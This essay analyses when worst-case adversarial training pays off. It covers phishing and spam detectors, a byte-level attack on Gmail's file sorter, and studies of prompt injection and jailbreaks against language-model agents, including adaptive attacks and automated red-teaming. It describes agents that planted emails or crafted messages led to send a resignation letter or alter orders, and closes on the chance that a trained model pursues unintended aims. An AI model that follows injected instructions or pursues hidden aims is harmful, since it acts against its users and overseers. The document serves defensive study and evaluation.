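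In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, worst-case training lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 10.0 points (c) and raised accuracy on attacked inputs by 45.8 points (g), so attackers had to account for at least 18% of inputs for it to reduce total errors. For the leaderboard's most robust model, this threshold is about 7%, even compared with the best standard model, assuming that the standard model fails every attack. The network from Wu, Song and colleagues lowers the threshold to about 5%. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, that 5% falls to 0.5%.

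Whether worst-case training is worthwhile depends on how skilled attackers are as well as how common they are. If attackers find a harmful change only one time in ten when one exists, the leaderboard model gains only about two points of accuracy on attacked pictures. About 73% of inputs would then have to come from attackers to justify the model's lower clean accuracy.

For a language model, one successful attack may do thousands of times as much harm as one wrongful refusal. If it does 10,000 times as much, and we ignore computation, a filter that wrongly refuses 44% of requests has to stop an attack that would otherwise succeed about once in every 23,000 requests to be worthwhile. If the wrongful refusal rate is 0.38%, once in 2.6 million requests is enough, and if it is 0.05%, once in 20 million is enough.

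## Whether real attackers look for the worst case

All of these break-even rates depend on what attackers do. Few researchers had checked this when Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) published *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. At a seminar on machine-learning security that July, people from industry had repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients to fool a model. They then studied three cases from industry.

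### What gets past working detectors

The first case was a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to collect passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked closely at a small number of the remaining pages and found easy tricks that were decades old.

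Some attacks take almost no effort. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) points out that a detector that identifies brands by their logos fails if the attacker leaves the logo out. Removing the logo requires no knowledge of the model's parameters, and it is a large, visible change, so training against small pixel changes wouldn't prepare a model for it.

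A phishing page has to fool a person as well as the detector. For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues obtained hundreds of pages that had got past one layer of a commercial detector, and found that most were poorly made. They showed some good and some bad ones to 126 people without saying the study was about phishing. Most people easily recognised some of the pages, but a few well-made ones fooled most participants, including IT experts. A developer who counts every missed page as an equal loss therefore overstates the harm from the clumsy ones.

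The second case was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block attacks that rely on volume, such as sending many test messages to learn what gets through. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may never find out what stopped a message. This makes it hard to run the kind of search that worst-case training assumes.

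The third case was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its pages first and the winners submitted theirs last, so using fewer queries didn't mean doing less work. Researchers seldom measure that work. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

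These cases are evidence against the worst-case objective's assumption that attackers do as much damage as possible, whatever the expense or effort. They are much weaker evidence that attackers are irrational. A phisher who leaves out a logo because doing so works and takes no extra money or effort may still be maximising profit.

### How much access attackers have

Many attackers couldn't compute a gradient on the target model. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% said outsiders could see their model and submit inputs to it, which a white-box attack requires. The share was 34.6% for attacks that don't require access to the model.

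The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could submit. The last column shows how many queries 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Published attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
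| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers have more access than they usually do. However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on every system that allows more, and about 24% of respondents (the bottom rows combined) allow at least that many. Almost half also said they adapt third-party models. If such a model is public, attackers can practise on it without querying the target.

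Network intrusion detectors, which scan computer traffic for signs of an attack, are among the hardest systems for attackers to reach. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) call white-box attacks on these detectors highly unrealistic because outsiders can neither see nor query the detectors. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes a similar case, especially for detectors whose models keep changing.

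elShehaby and Matrawy nevertheless gave their simulated attacker full access and tested about 2,200 configurations. Attacks succeeded less often against networks with fewer layers. They also generally succeeded less often when the network used fewer features of the traffic, since each feature is another number that the attacker can shift slightly. A small network built this way withstood the attacks better than larger networks with worst-case training.

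The small networks lost very little accuracy. A network with one hidden layer and 30 features classified 99.94% of unmodified traffic correctly after eight seconds of training, compared with 99.98% after 37 seconds for a network with five hidden layers and all 123 features.

The experiment also gives attackers an advantage by letting them edit the recorded features directly. A real attacker has to send traffic that produces those feature values and still carries out the attack. However, all three attacks in the experiment follow the gradient in similar ways. A different kind of search might do better, as the Carlini–Wagner attack did against probabilistic training.

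### When other measures cost less than robust training

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should first try to make attacks harder to carry out. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. If all errors are equally costly, the robust model is better when the share p of inputs that come from attackers satisfies

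p × A > z

For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

This is the same as the earlier condition, a > c / (c + g), if attacks always fool the ordinary model and don't lower the robust model's accuracy. The second assumption favours robust training, lowering the required share of attacks from about 7% to about 6% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard. But Raff and colleagues may overstate how much computation robust training needs. They put it at 100 to over 1,000 times that of standard training, while Bartoldson and colleagues gave a factor of nine for the usual ten-step attack.

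Their alternatives include asking users to register with a credit card, adding rules written by people, and retraining the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. They tested the argument on eight cases, drawn mostly from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI run by the non-profit organisation MITRE. Four of the cases show how the argument works:

| Case | What happened | What Raff and colleagues recommend |
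|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax system | Criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a face check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices | Fingerprints, or registration in person |
| Patterned hat | Researchers printed a sticker that stops face recognition from identifying the wearer | A person to check the picture, since the sticker is obvious |
| Leaked face-recognition data | A badly configured web service exposed a company's code and training data | Better data security, with robust training as a second defence |
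| Cylance antivirus | Researchers copied text from the product's list of safe files into malicious ones, which then passed as harmless | Robust training |

Cylance needed a robust model because it sold its product to the public, so anyone could take as long as they liked to reverse-engineer it. In most of the other cases, Raff and colleagues think that a change elsewhere in the system would have been enough, or that the attack posed too little risk to need a defense.

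The eight cases can't show how common each kind of attack is, because several are demonstrations by researchers and Raff and colleagues left out attacks carried out entirely by hand. Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, whose attackers have more resources or more to gain.

### Thirteen bytes against Gmail's file sorter

A study of Gmail shows that an optimised attack can sometimes be the easy option. Gmail scans attachments for malicious software in stages. After a quick check for known threats, a sorting stage identifies each file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner. That stage included Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of each file. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another type of file, the PDF scanner may never receive it, so an attacker who causes this mistake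 doesn't need to disguise the malicious code from the scanner that would detect it.

Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same parameters as the public version. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) could therefore compute gradients on an exact copy. They adapted other researchers' algorithm for jailbreaking language models. It uses the gradient to find the most promising bytes to change, tries many replacements and keeps the best. They let it change only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as those in comments.

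| Version of Magika | What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ignoring whether the file still works | The exact model | 5 | 90% |
| Original, with the file still working | The exact model | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained from a different random start | One similar model | 10 | 35% |
| Repaired | 512 similar models | 50 | 20% |

The repair scrambles the input with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, before the model reads it. The model learns to classify scrambled files, but an attacker without the secret key can't tell how changing a byte will affect what the model receives. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

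The repaired version isn't directly comparable with the original, because the attacker no longer has the exact model. Judging by the third row, hiding the parameters explains part of the improvement. But hiding them wasn't enough, since attackers who trained many similar models did almost as well as with the original. The defence also only partly fits Kerckhoffs's principle. The key is small and the method is public, but the model was trained on files scrambled with one particular key, so changing the key would mean retraining it.

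Nasr and colleagues also tried worst-case training and rejected it. Clean accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when they trained against changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90% for 15 bytes. With so many users, even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of people. Attackers who changed more bytes than the model had been trained for still succeeded almost every time.

The success rates in the table are for fooling Magika, which is only part of getting malicious software through Gmail. To show that the whole attack was possible, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular scanners already missed, removed its extension and changed the file to fool Magika and older file-type checks. Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts, and it opened normally on one version of Linux. On other systems, a victim might have to restore the extension first. The researchers had Google's permission,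 so the study shows what a skilled attacker could have done, but not that any criminal did it.

### Why past attacks understate the danger

Attackers have little reason to improve a method that works. Suppose a phisher has $400 to spend. A crude page costs $10 and gets past the detector 20% of the time, so $400 buys 40 pages, of which 8 get through. An optimised page costs $400 in an expert's time and gets through 90% of the time. The phisher therefore buys crude pages, so the developer's records contain only crude pages.

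The developer now improves the detector until it misses only 2% of crude pages. An average of 0.8 out of forty crude pages would then get through, so the attacker does better to spend the same money on one optimised page, which has a 90% chance. Based on past attacks, the developer expects to miss 2% of pages, but the detector misses 90% of those that arrive. The improvement was still worthwhile, because the average number of pages that get through for the same money falls from 8 to 0.9.

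In general, the optimised method is the better purchase when

cost of optimised page / cost of crude page < success rate of optimised page / success rate of crude page

An optimised page was worth buying against the old detector only if it cost less than $45, but against the new one the limit is $450. Improving a defence against crude attacks therefore makes the worst-case attacker more realistic. Raff and colleagues similarly expect that if companies strengthen only their other defences, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort.

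Developers also can't record attacks that nobody notices. Suppose 90 attacks are crude and 10 are optimised. If the developer notices half of the crude attacks but only 5% of the optimised ones, the records will contain, on average, 45 crude attacks and 0.5 optimised ones. Optimised attacks would then make up about 1% of the records but 10% of all attacks.

The phishing data may have this gap. The detector that Draganovic and colleagues describe sends a page to experts only if its confidence that the page imitates a known brand is neither high nor low. If the confidence is low, it treats the page as harmless. An attacker who used gradients well would push the confidence as low as possible, so the experts would never see the page. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied pages about which a detector was uncertain. They acknowledge the limits of their search and, on whether real attackers compute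 gradients, write "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Public records are incomplete too. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 12 real attacks that targeted or used machine learning and were missing from ATLAS. For the one attack it discusses as an example, the sources didn't include what the attackers had known about their target. Practitioners may not be able to fill the gap. When Grosse and colleagues asked them how likely they were to notice an attack, the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use.

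### Whether AI makes the search cheaper

AI could change attackers' choices by making optimised attacks cheaper. If an optimised phishing page cost $40 instead of $400, the phisher could buy ten, and nine would get through. That is more than the eight crude pages that got past the old detector, so even a phisher facing that detector would switch to optimised pages.

Labour is probably a large part of the current cost of an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that can produce varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not finding the adversarial example. AI that writes and tests software could do much of that work. Methods can also move easily between fields. In the Gmail study, turning a jailbreaking algorithm into an attack on a file sorter took only one important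 change.

In the best-documented thefts, though, attackers have used AI for other purposes or hardly at all. The criminals in the Chinese tax case used it to impersonate people. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). Futurism reported the same month that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was this tool, which was Binance's own, and that the other steps needed no AI.

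If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence about whether AI helps attackers search. It does show that a well-funded attacker may search patiently for a weak point anywhere in an organisation, including its staff. Such an attacker is closer to a maximiser than the typical phisher is, but has far more options than the perturbation set S contains. Worst-case training of one model would leave most of those options open.

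The theft also shows that adding AI to a company's systems can give attackers another place to look. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks inside products that don't appear to use machine learning.

### Telling a lack of skill from a lack of need

How long a defence against crude attacks lasts depends partly on why attackers use them. Attackers who have a better method but haven't needed it can switch within days, while those without one first have to learn or buy one, or wait for someone to publish a tool.

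The 2021 contest offers a little evidence about whether attackers need gradients. The participants had a clear reason to search efficiently, yet two of the top three teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. This suggests that even skilled people often didn't need gradients to evade the detectors of the time. We can't infer from the contest what ordinary criminals could do if those methods stopped working.

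A developer could learn more by blocking a popular trick without warning and tracking what each attacker does next. If better attacks appear quickly, the attackers were already capable of them but hadn't needed them. If the same people keep trying small variations of the blocked trick, they probably lack the skill to do better. An attacker who disappears is harder to interpret, because they may have given up or found an easier target. If companies shared records, they could more easily tell a phisher who has moved to another service from one who has stopped.

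Records of failed attempts would also help show whether attackers look for the worst case. An attacker following a gradient or searching systematically should leave a series of related inputs in those records, unless they practised on a copy of the model. Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods that can recognise adversarial examples after an attack.

A developer can look for unnoticed attacks by having people check a random sample of the inputs the model accepted, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If they check 3,000 and find no attacks, the developer can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of accepted inputs, provided the checkers can recognise an attack. That is precise enough for the image classifiers in the previous section, where worst-case training was worthwhile only if attackers accounted for at least several percent of inputs.

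If a language-model filter is worth having even when it stops only one harmful attack in 20 million requests, the available evidence is far too imprecise to show whether it is needed. Ruling out attacks at that rate would take about 60 million checks, so the developer has to decide whether to use the filter without knowing how often such attacks occur.

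## What happens when attackers adapt or try many times

An accurate count of attacks can still mislead a developer, because it treats each attempt separately. An attacker who guesses badly but can keep guessing will often find a weak point eventually, and one who learns from each failure will find it sooner. Either can end up using the attack that a maximiser would have picked at the start.

### How blind guesses add up

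If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.05% | 1,386 | 5,990 |
| One in a million | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

If a picture only just passes Robey and colleagues' 99% test, someone who makes random changes to it has an even chance of fooling the model within 69 attempts. A person working by hand is very unlikely to find a weak point that covers a millionth of the perturbation set, but a computer with its own copy of the model could. Rossolini's 700,000 random changes to a picture would give about an even chance of finding it.

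The same arithmetic applies to the two defences. Suppose an attacker picks one of the three options at random on each attempt, with repeats allowed, and keeps only the most damaging result. They find option 1 within n attempts with probability 1 − (2/3)^n, and A's loss rises accordingly.

| Attempts | Chance of finding option 1 | Average loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 2.67 | 4 |
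| 2 | 56% | 3.78 | 4 |
| 3 | 70% | 4.52 | 4 |
| 5 | 87% | 5.34 | 4 |
| 10 | 98% | 5.91 | 4 |

B is the better defence from the third attempt onward. If the attacker remembers which options they have tried and never repeats one, A's loss is already 4.33 after two attempts.

An attacker can therefore make up for a lack of skill by trying many times. An attacker who makes ten random attempts uses option 1 as often as a quantal attacker with a λ of about 0.95 who chooses once. If the losses are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that λ becomes about 4.7, within the range of 4 to 16 estimated for people in experiments.

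These figures assume that only the best result counts, as when an attacker practises on a copy or only needs to extract a secret once. If every attempt does damage and the attacker never learns, A loses 2.67 per attempt and remains the better defence. But if the attacker notices how well option 1 works and keeps using it, A's total loss first exceeds B's at the fifth attempt, at 21.3 versus 20.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Test results for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, show how wrong this assumption can be. The tests covered prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. VentureBeat reported the success rates from the model's February 2026 system card, the document in which a developer describes its safety tests. When the agent operated a computer through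 its screen, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards around the model lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 79% by the eighth attempt and near certainty by the thirtieth. They probably fell short because some test scenarios were much harder than others. For example, if attacks succeed 20% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate is 10% per attempt, but no number of attempts raises the share of scenarios breached above 50%. An average rate can therefore overstate what blind repetition achieves against a given target. This limit offers little protection if attackers can choose the target, since they can look for a scenario where attacks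 sometimes succeed.

### Forecasting failures from a small test

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts before releasing it to users who will send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for predicting failures that are too rare to appear in the test. They start by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows a particular harmful behaviour. Many prompts that the model almost always refuses still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. If n prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

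1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, which a small test will probably miss. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows, with each tenfold increase in prompts shrinking the magnitude of its logarithm by roughly the same proportion.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts gets a harmful answer one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the most dangerous of 1,000 gets one one time in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast for the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts is 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, and for 100,000 prompts it is about 2%. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They justify it with extreme value theory, the branch of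 statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

One test of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 automatically written prompts for each. Forecasts of the risk from 90,000 prompts, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt, across a wider range of test sizes, were that close 72% of the time. Their average error was about fiftyfold, so some must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of using only the most dangerous ones, had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

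Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a less capable model or fewer from a more capable one. They chose the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two options differed more than a hundredfold. In one example, the less capable model was the better choice because it could produce ten times as many prompts. Attackers with little skill but a lot of computing power face the same choice.

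The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in prompts, which is still far fewer than a popular product receives. They also assume that the prompts sent after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their prompts to the model, in which case the highest probabilities found in the test would predict later ones poorly.

### Learning from each attempt

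If a developer makes a failure ten times rarer, an attacker who guesses at random needs ten times as many attempts, but one who gets useful feedback may need only a few more. Suppose one input in a million causes a failure, and each attempt reveals which half of the remaining inputs contains it. The attacker can find it in twenty attempts, because halving a million twenty times leaves a single input. If the developer makes the failure a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs ten more attempts.

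Real feedback is rarely so informative, but it does help. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared an attacking language model that made independent attempts with one that saw the result of each attempt and revised the next. With the same number of queries to the target, revising worked better, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

An adaptive attacker can also study how a defence works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences for language models, choosing and tuning an attack for each. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing against a fixed set of old attacks or a general-purpose search. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

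| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tried, 96% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95%, over 95%, 98% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Test that relies on a secret | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95%, every case tried |

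The three defences trained on known attacks did no better than those that only added instructions to the prompt, even though MetaSecAlign, one of the three, had let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers. Training classifiers on attacks computed in advance also failed against new attacks, while training that searched for new attacks as the model changed gave real protection. By that standard, the three defences don't use worst-case training, because they lower the average loss on a collection of past attacks. This is closer to average-case training, even though every attack in the collection is malicious.

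Keeping a defense's design secret can add little protection. An automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of how it works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The perfect score is for the whole group, so a typical participant may not be able to break every defence. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of breaking a defence, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. The group's score is the relevant one for a developer whose system is open to the public, because one success may be enough.

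These tests measure whether someone can break a defence, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't limit the attacker's computation, so the results don't show how many real attackers would make the effort. However, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that they spent less than $10 producing a highly successful attack against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no added defences.

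Adapting an attack doesn't always improve it. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of automated attack against eight defences, and the adapted version did at least as well as the original in 16 of the 24 combinations. In the other eight, the original attack, designed for the undefended model, worked better. The defences may have left the weakness in place but made it harder to identify which changes were helping during the search, as defences that distort gradients do. Developers therefore need to test against the original attacks as well as the adapted ones.

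### When the defender moves again

Tests like these keep the defence fixed while the attacker revises the attack, but once the system is deployed, a developer who notices a successful attack can change the defence. The damage therefore depends on how long the attack keeps working.

Suppose a developer uses defence A against 300 attackers who choose at random. A loses 1.33 units less than B per attack on average, so the developer saves about 400 units. Then attackers learn that option 1 is the best choice, and everyone uses it. A now loses 2 units more than B per attack, but the developer still loses less overall than if it had used B from the start, as long as it switches to B before 200 more attacks.

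Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well this approach works against jailbreaks. They used six kinds of jailbreak on three language models, each protected by a filter that checks prompts. Their best method works as follows:

1. Observe one successful example of each kind of jailbreak.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 variations on each example, asking for different kinds of harmful help.
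3. Retrain the filter on the variations and on ordinary prompts, and set its threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

The success rate fell more than 240-fold for new jailbreaks of the same kinds, and more than 15-fold for modified versions that the filter hadn't seen. Averaged over both tests, about 12% of jailbreaks got through when the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when they also used the variations.

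Peng and colleagues chose the modified versions in advance, so the 15-fold fall doesn't show how the filter would perform against an attacker who studied it after the update. They warn that attackers who know about the method may design attacks around it. The method also requires the developer to notice a jailbreak soon after it works. They think a rapid response may not be enough when one harmful answer can cause great damage. Rapid response is more useful when misuse takes many exchanges with the model, or when people tend to test a jailbreak on something trivial, like making the model swear, before using it for something dangerous.

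Developers can gain time by finding attacks before outsiders do. The UK government's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to retrain the classifiers that monitor its models. OpenAI also uses automated attackers, and its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that looks for weaknesses in an agent that operates a web browser. In one successful attack, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead.

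When OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new kind of attack, the company trains the agent to resist it, strengthens the surrounding safeguards and releases an update. The automated attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning. Even so, OpenAI thinks prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### Whether retraining keeps up

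A developer can easily overestimate the benefit of retraining, as Google's experience with Gemini shows. Shi and colleagues generated thousands of successful prompt injections and used them to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions. They then tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, which had succeeded 92% of the time against the old model but only 18% against the new one. Attacks designed for Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often. All the attacks in the table try to make the model leak a user's passport number, using either an email tool that was part of the training or a calendar tool that wasn't.

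| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, ordinary language | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor–critic, ordinary language | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search, random text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Almost all attacks that used random text stopped working, but the best attack in ordinary language still nearly always succeeded with the calendar tool. For an attacker who could choose the search method and the tool, the success rate would have fallen by only about five percentage points.

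This attacker is also weaker than the one in worst-case training because they must write one message that works for many users without knowing what those users will ask or what their private data contains.

A much simpler measure, adding a warning to the prompt after the untrusted material, worked better against tree search, the strongest attack. It reduced the attack's success rate with the calendar tool to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. But the warning told the model not to reveal private information, so it could also stop the model from sharing data when a user wants it to.

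OpenAI's newer method comes closer to worst-case training because the attacker keeps learning as the defenders learn. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, a model that specialises in attacks, against a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red gets a reward when its attack succeeds, and a defender gets one when it resists the attack and completes its original task. The project used about as much computation as the final stage of training for one of OpenAI's main models.

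In Balcan and colleagues' linear model, two sides trained in turn can keep reacting to each other without either improving. Wallace and colleagues checked for this in a smaller experiment by testing attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, which suggests that they were gaining skill and not just reacting to the latest opponent. Defenders also became more robust when they trained against a learning attacker than against a fixed one. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the full version uses many defenders.

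### What had improved by late 2026

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), one class of attack succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of general ability. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports success rates from an August update to the system card. About 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user writes the malicious instructions, succeeded against Sol. For indirect attacks, which are hidden in material that an agent reads, average success rates ranged from 2.94% to 3.77% across the model's three versions.

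If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 18 indirect attempts (at 3.77% each) or almost 1,400 direct ones (at 0.05% each). The Opus 4.6 figures suggest that blind repetition would take more attempts than this in practice, although feedback could reduce the number.

Anthropic's models have improved as well. Digital Applied (2026), citing the Claude Fable 5 system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, in tests that allowed 200 attempts per scenario. 0DIN, a security company, tested jailbreaks it already knew about and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to the model before finishing its tests.

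Gemini's fall from 92% to 18% showed that results on known attacks are weaker evidence than results on adaptive ones. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a collection of human-written attacks from a 2025 competition. Wallace and colleagues also ran a harder test in similar scenarios, where GPT-Red could query each model and revise its attacks. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. On other difficult attacks and tasks kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

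In these tests, GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had only learned to attack models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would probably do better, and one with a different style might too. But the tests left out the deployed model's surrounding safeguards, which would make real attacks harder.

Automated attackers have also caught up with people, at least on some tasks. In OpenAI's copy of the 2025 competition, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. Less than a year earlier, people had beaten automated search in Nasr and colleagues' competition. The tests differ, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't generate. Part of GPT-Red's lead came from being able to query the target, since GPT-5.5 did much better with that ability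 and only matched the human participants without it. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, but others could train a similar model.

### Which deployments favour worst-case training

Being able to retry without penalty makes a clumsy attacker more like a maximiser, but developers can sometimes limit retries. If each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker with one account limited to 20 attempts has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 accounts, the attacker gets 6,000 attempts and a 95% chance, so the limit helps only if accounts are expensive or hard to obtain.

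A limit also does little against someone who can practise elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red refine its attacks on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancelling another customer's order. The attackers in the Gmail study had a similar advantage because Google had published the model.

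Feedback to attackers is harder to restrict in a chatbot than in a spam filter like Facebook's, which can delay its response. A chatbot has to answer, and attackers can tell even from a refusal that their last attempt failed. The developer can still hide the model's private reasoning and the probabilities behind its answers, both of which would help attackers judge whether they were getting closer.

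When attackers share methods, the typical attacker's skill matters less. If one skilled person publishes a way to use option 1, the share of attackers who always choose it can rise overnight past the 40% threshold found earlier. A developer who relies on A has to detect the new method and switch to B faster than the method spreads.

Irreversible harm is the strongest reason to prepare for the worst case, because a rapid response helps only against attacks after the first. An update to a browser agent can protect other users, but it can't take back a resignation letter the agent has already sent. If even one successful attack would be intolerable, the developer needs to find the attack before anyone uses it or prevent the system from taking the harmful action. For example, OpenAI's browser agent asks users to confirm certain important actions, such as purchases and emails. Where users check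 these requests carefully, a successful injection may only produce a draft that the user deletes, and the developer can rely more on fixing weaknesses as they appear.

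## When the possible adversary is the model being trained

In AI alignment, the adversary may be the model itself rather than an outsider such as a spammer, poacher or jailbreaker. A language model that writes software or runs experiments could have acquired aims in training that its developers never intended, and it could act on them when it gets the chance. The developers don't know whether it has such aims or, if it does, how competently it would pursue them.

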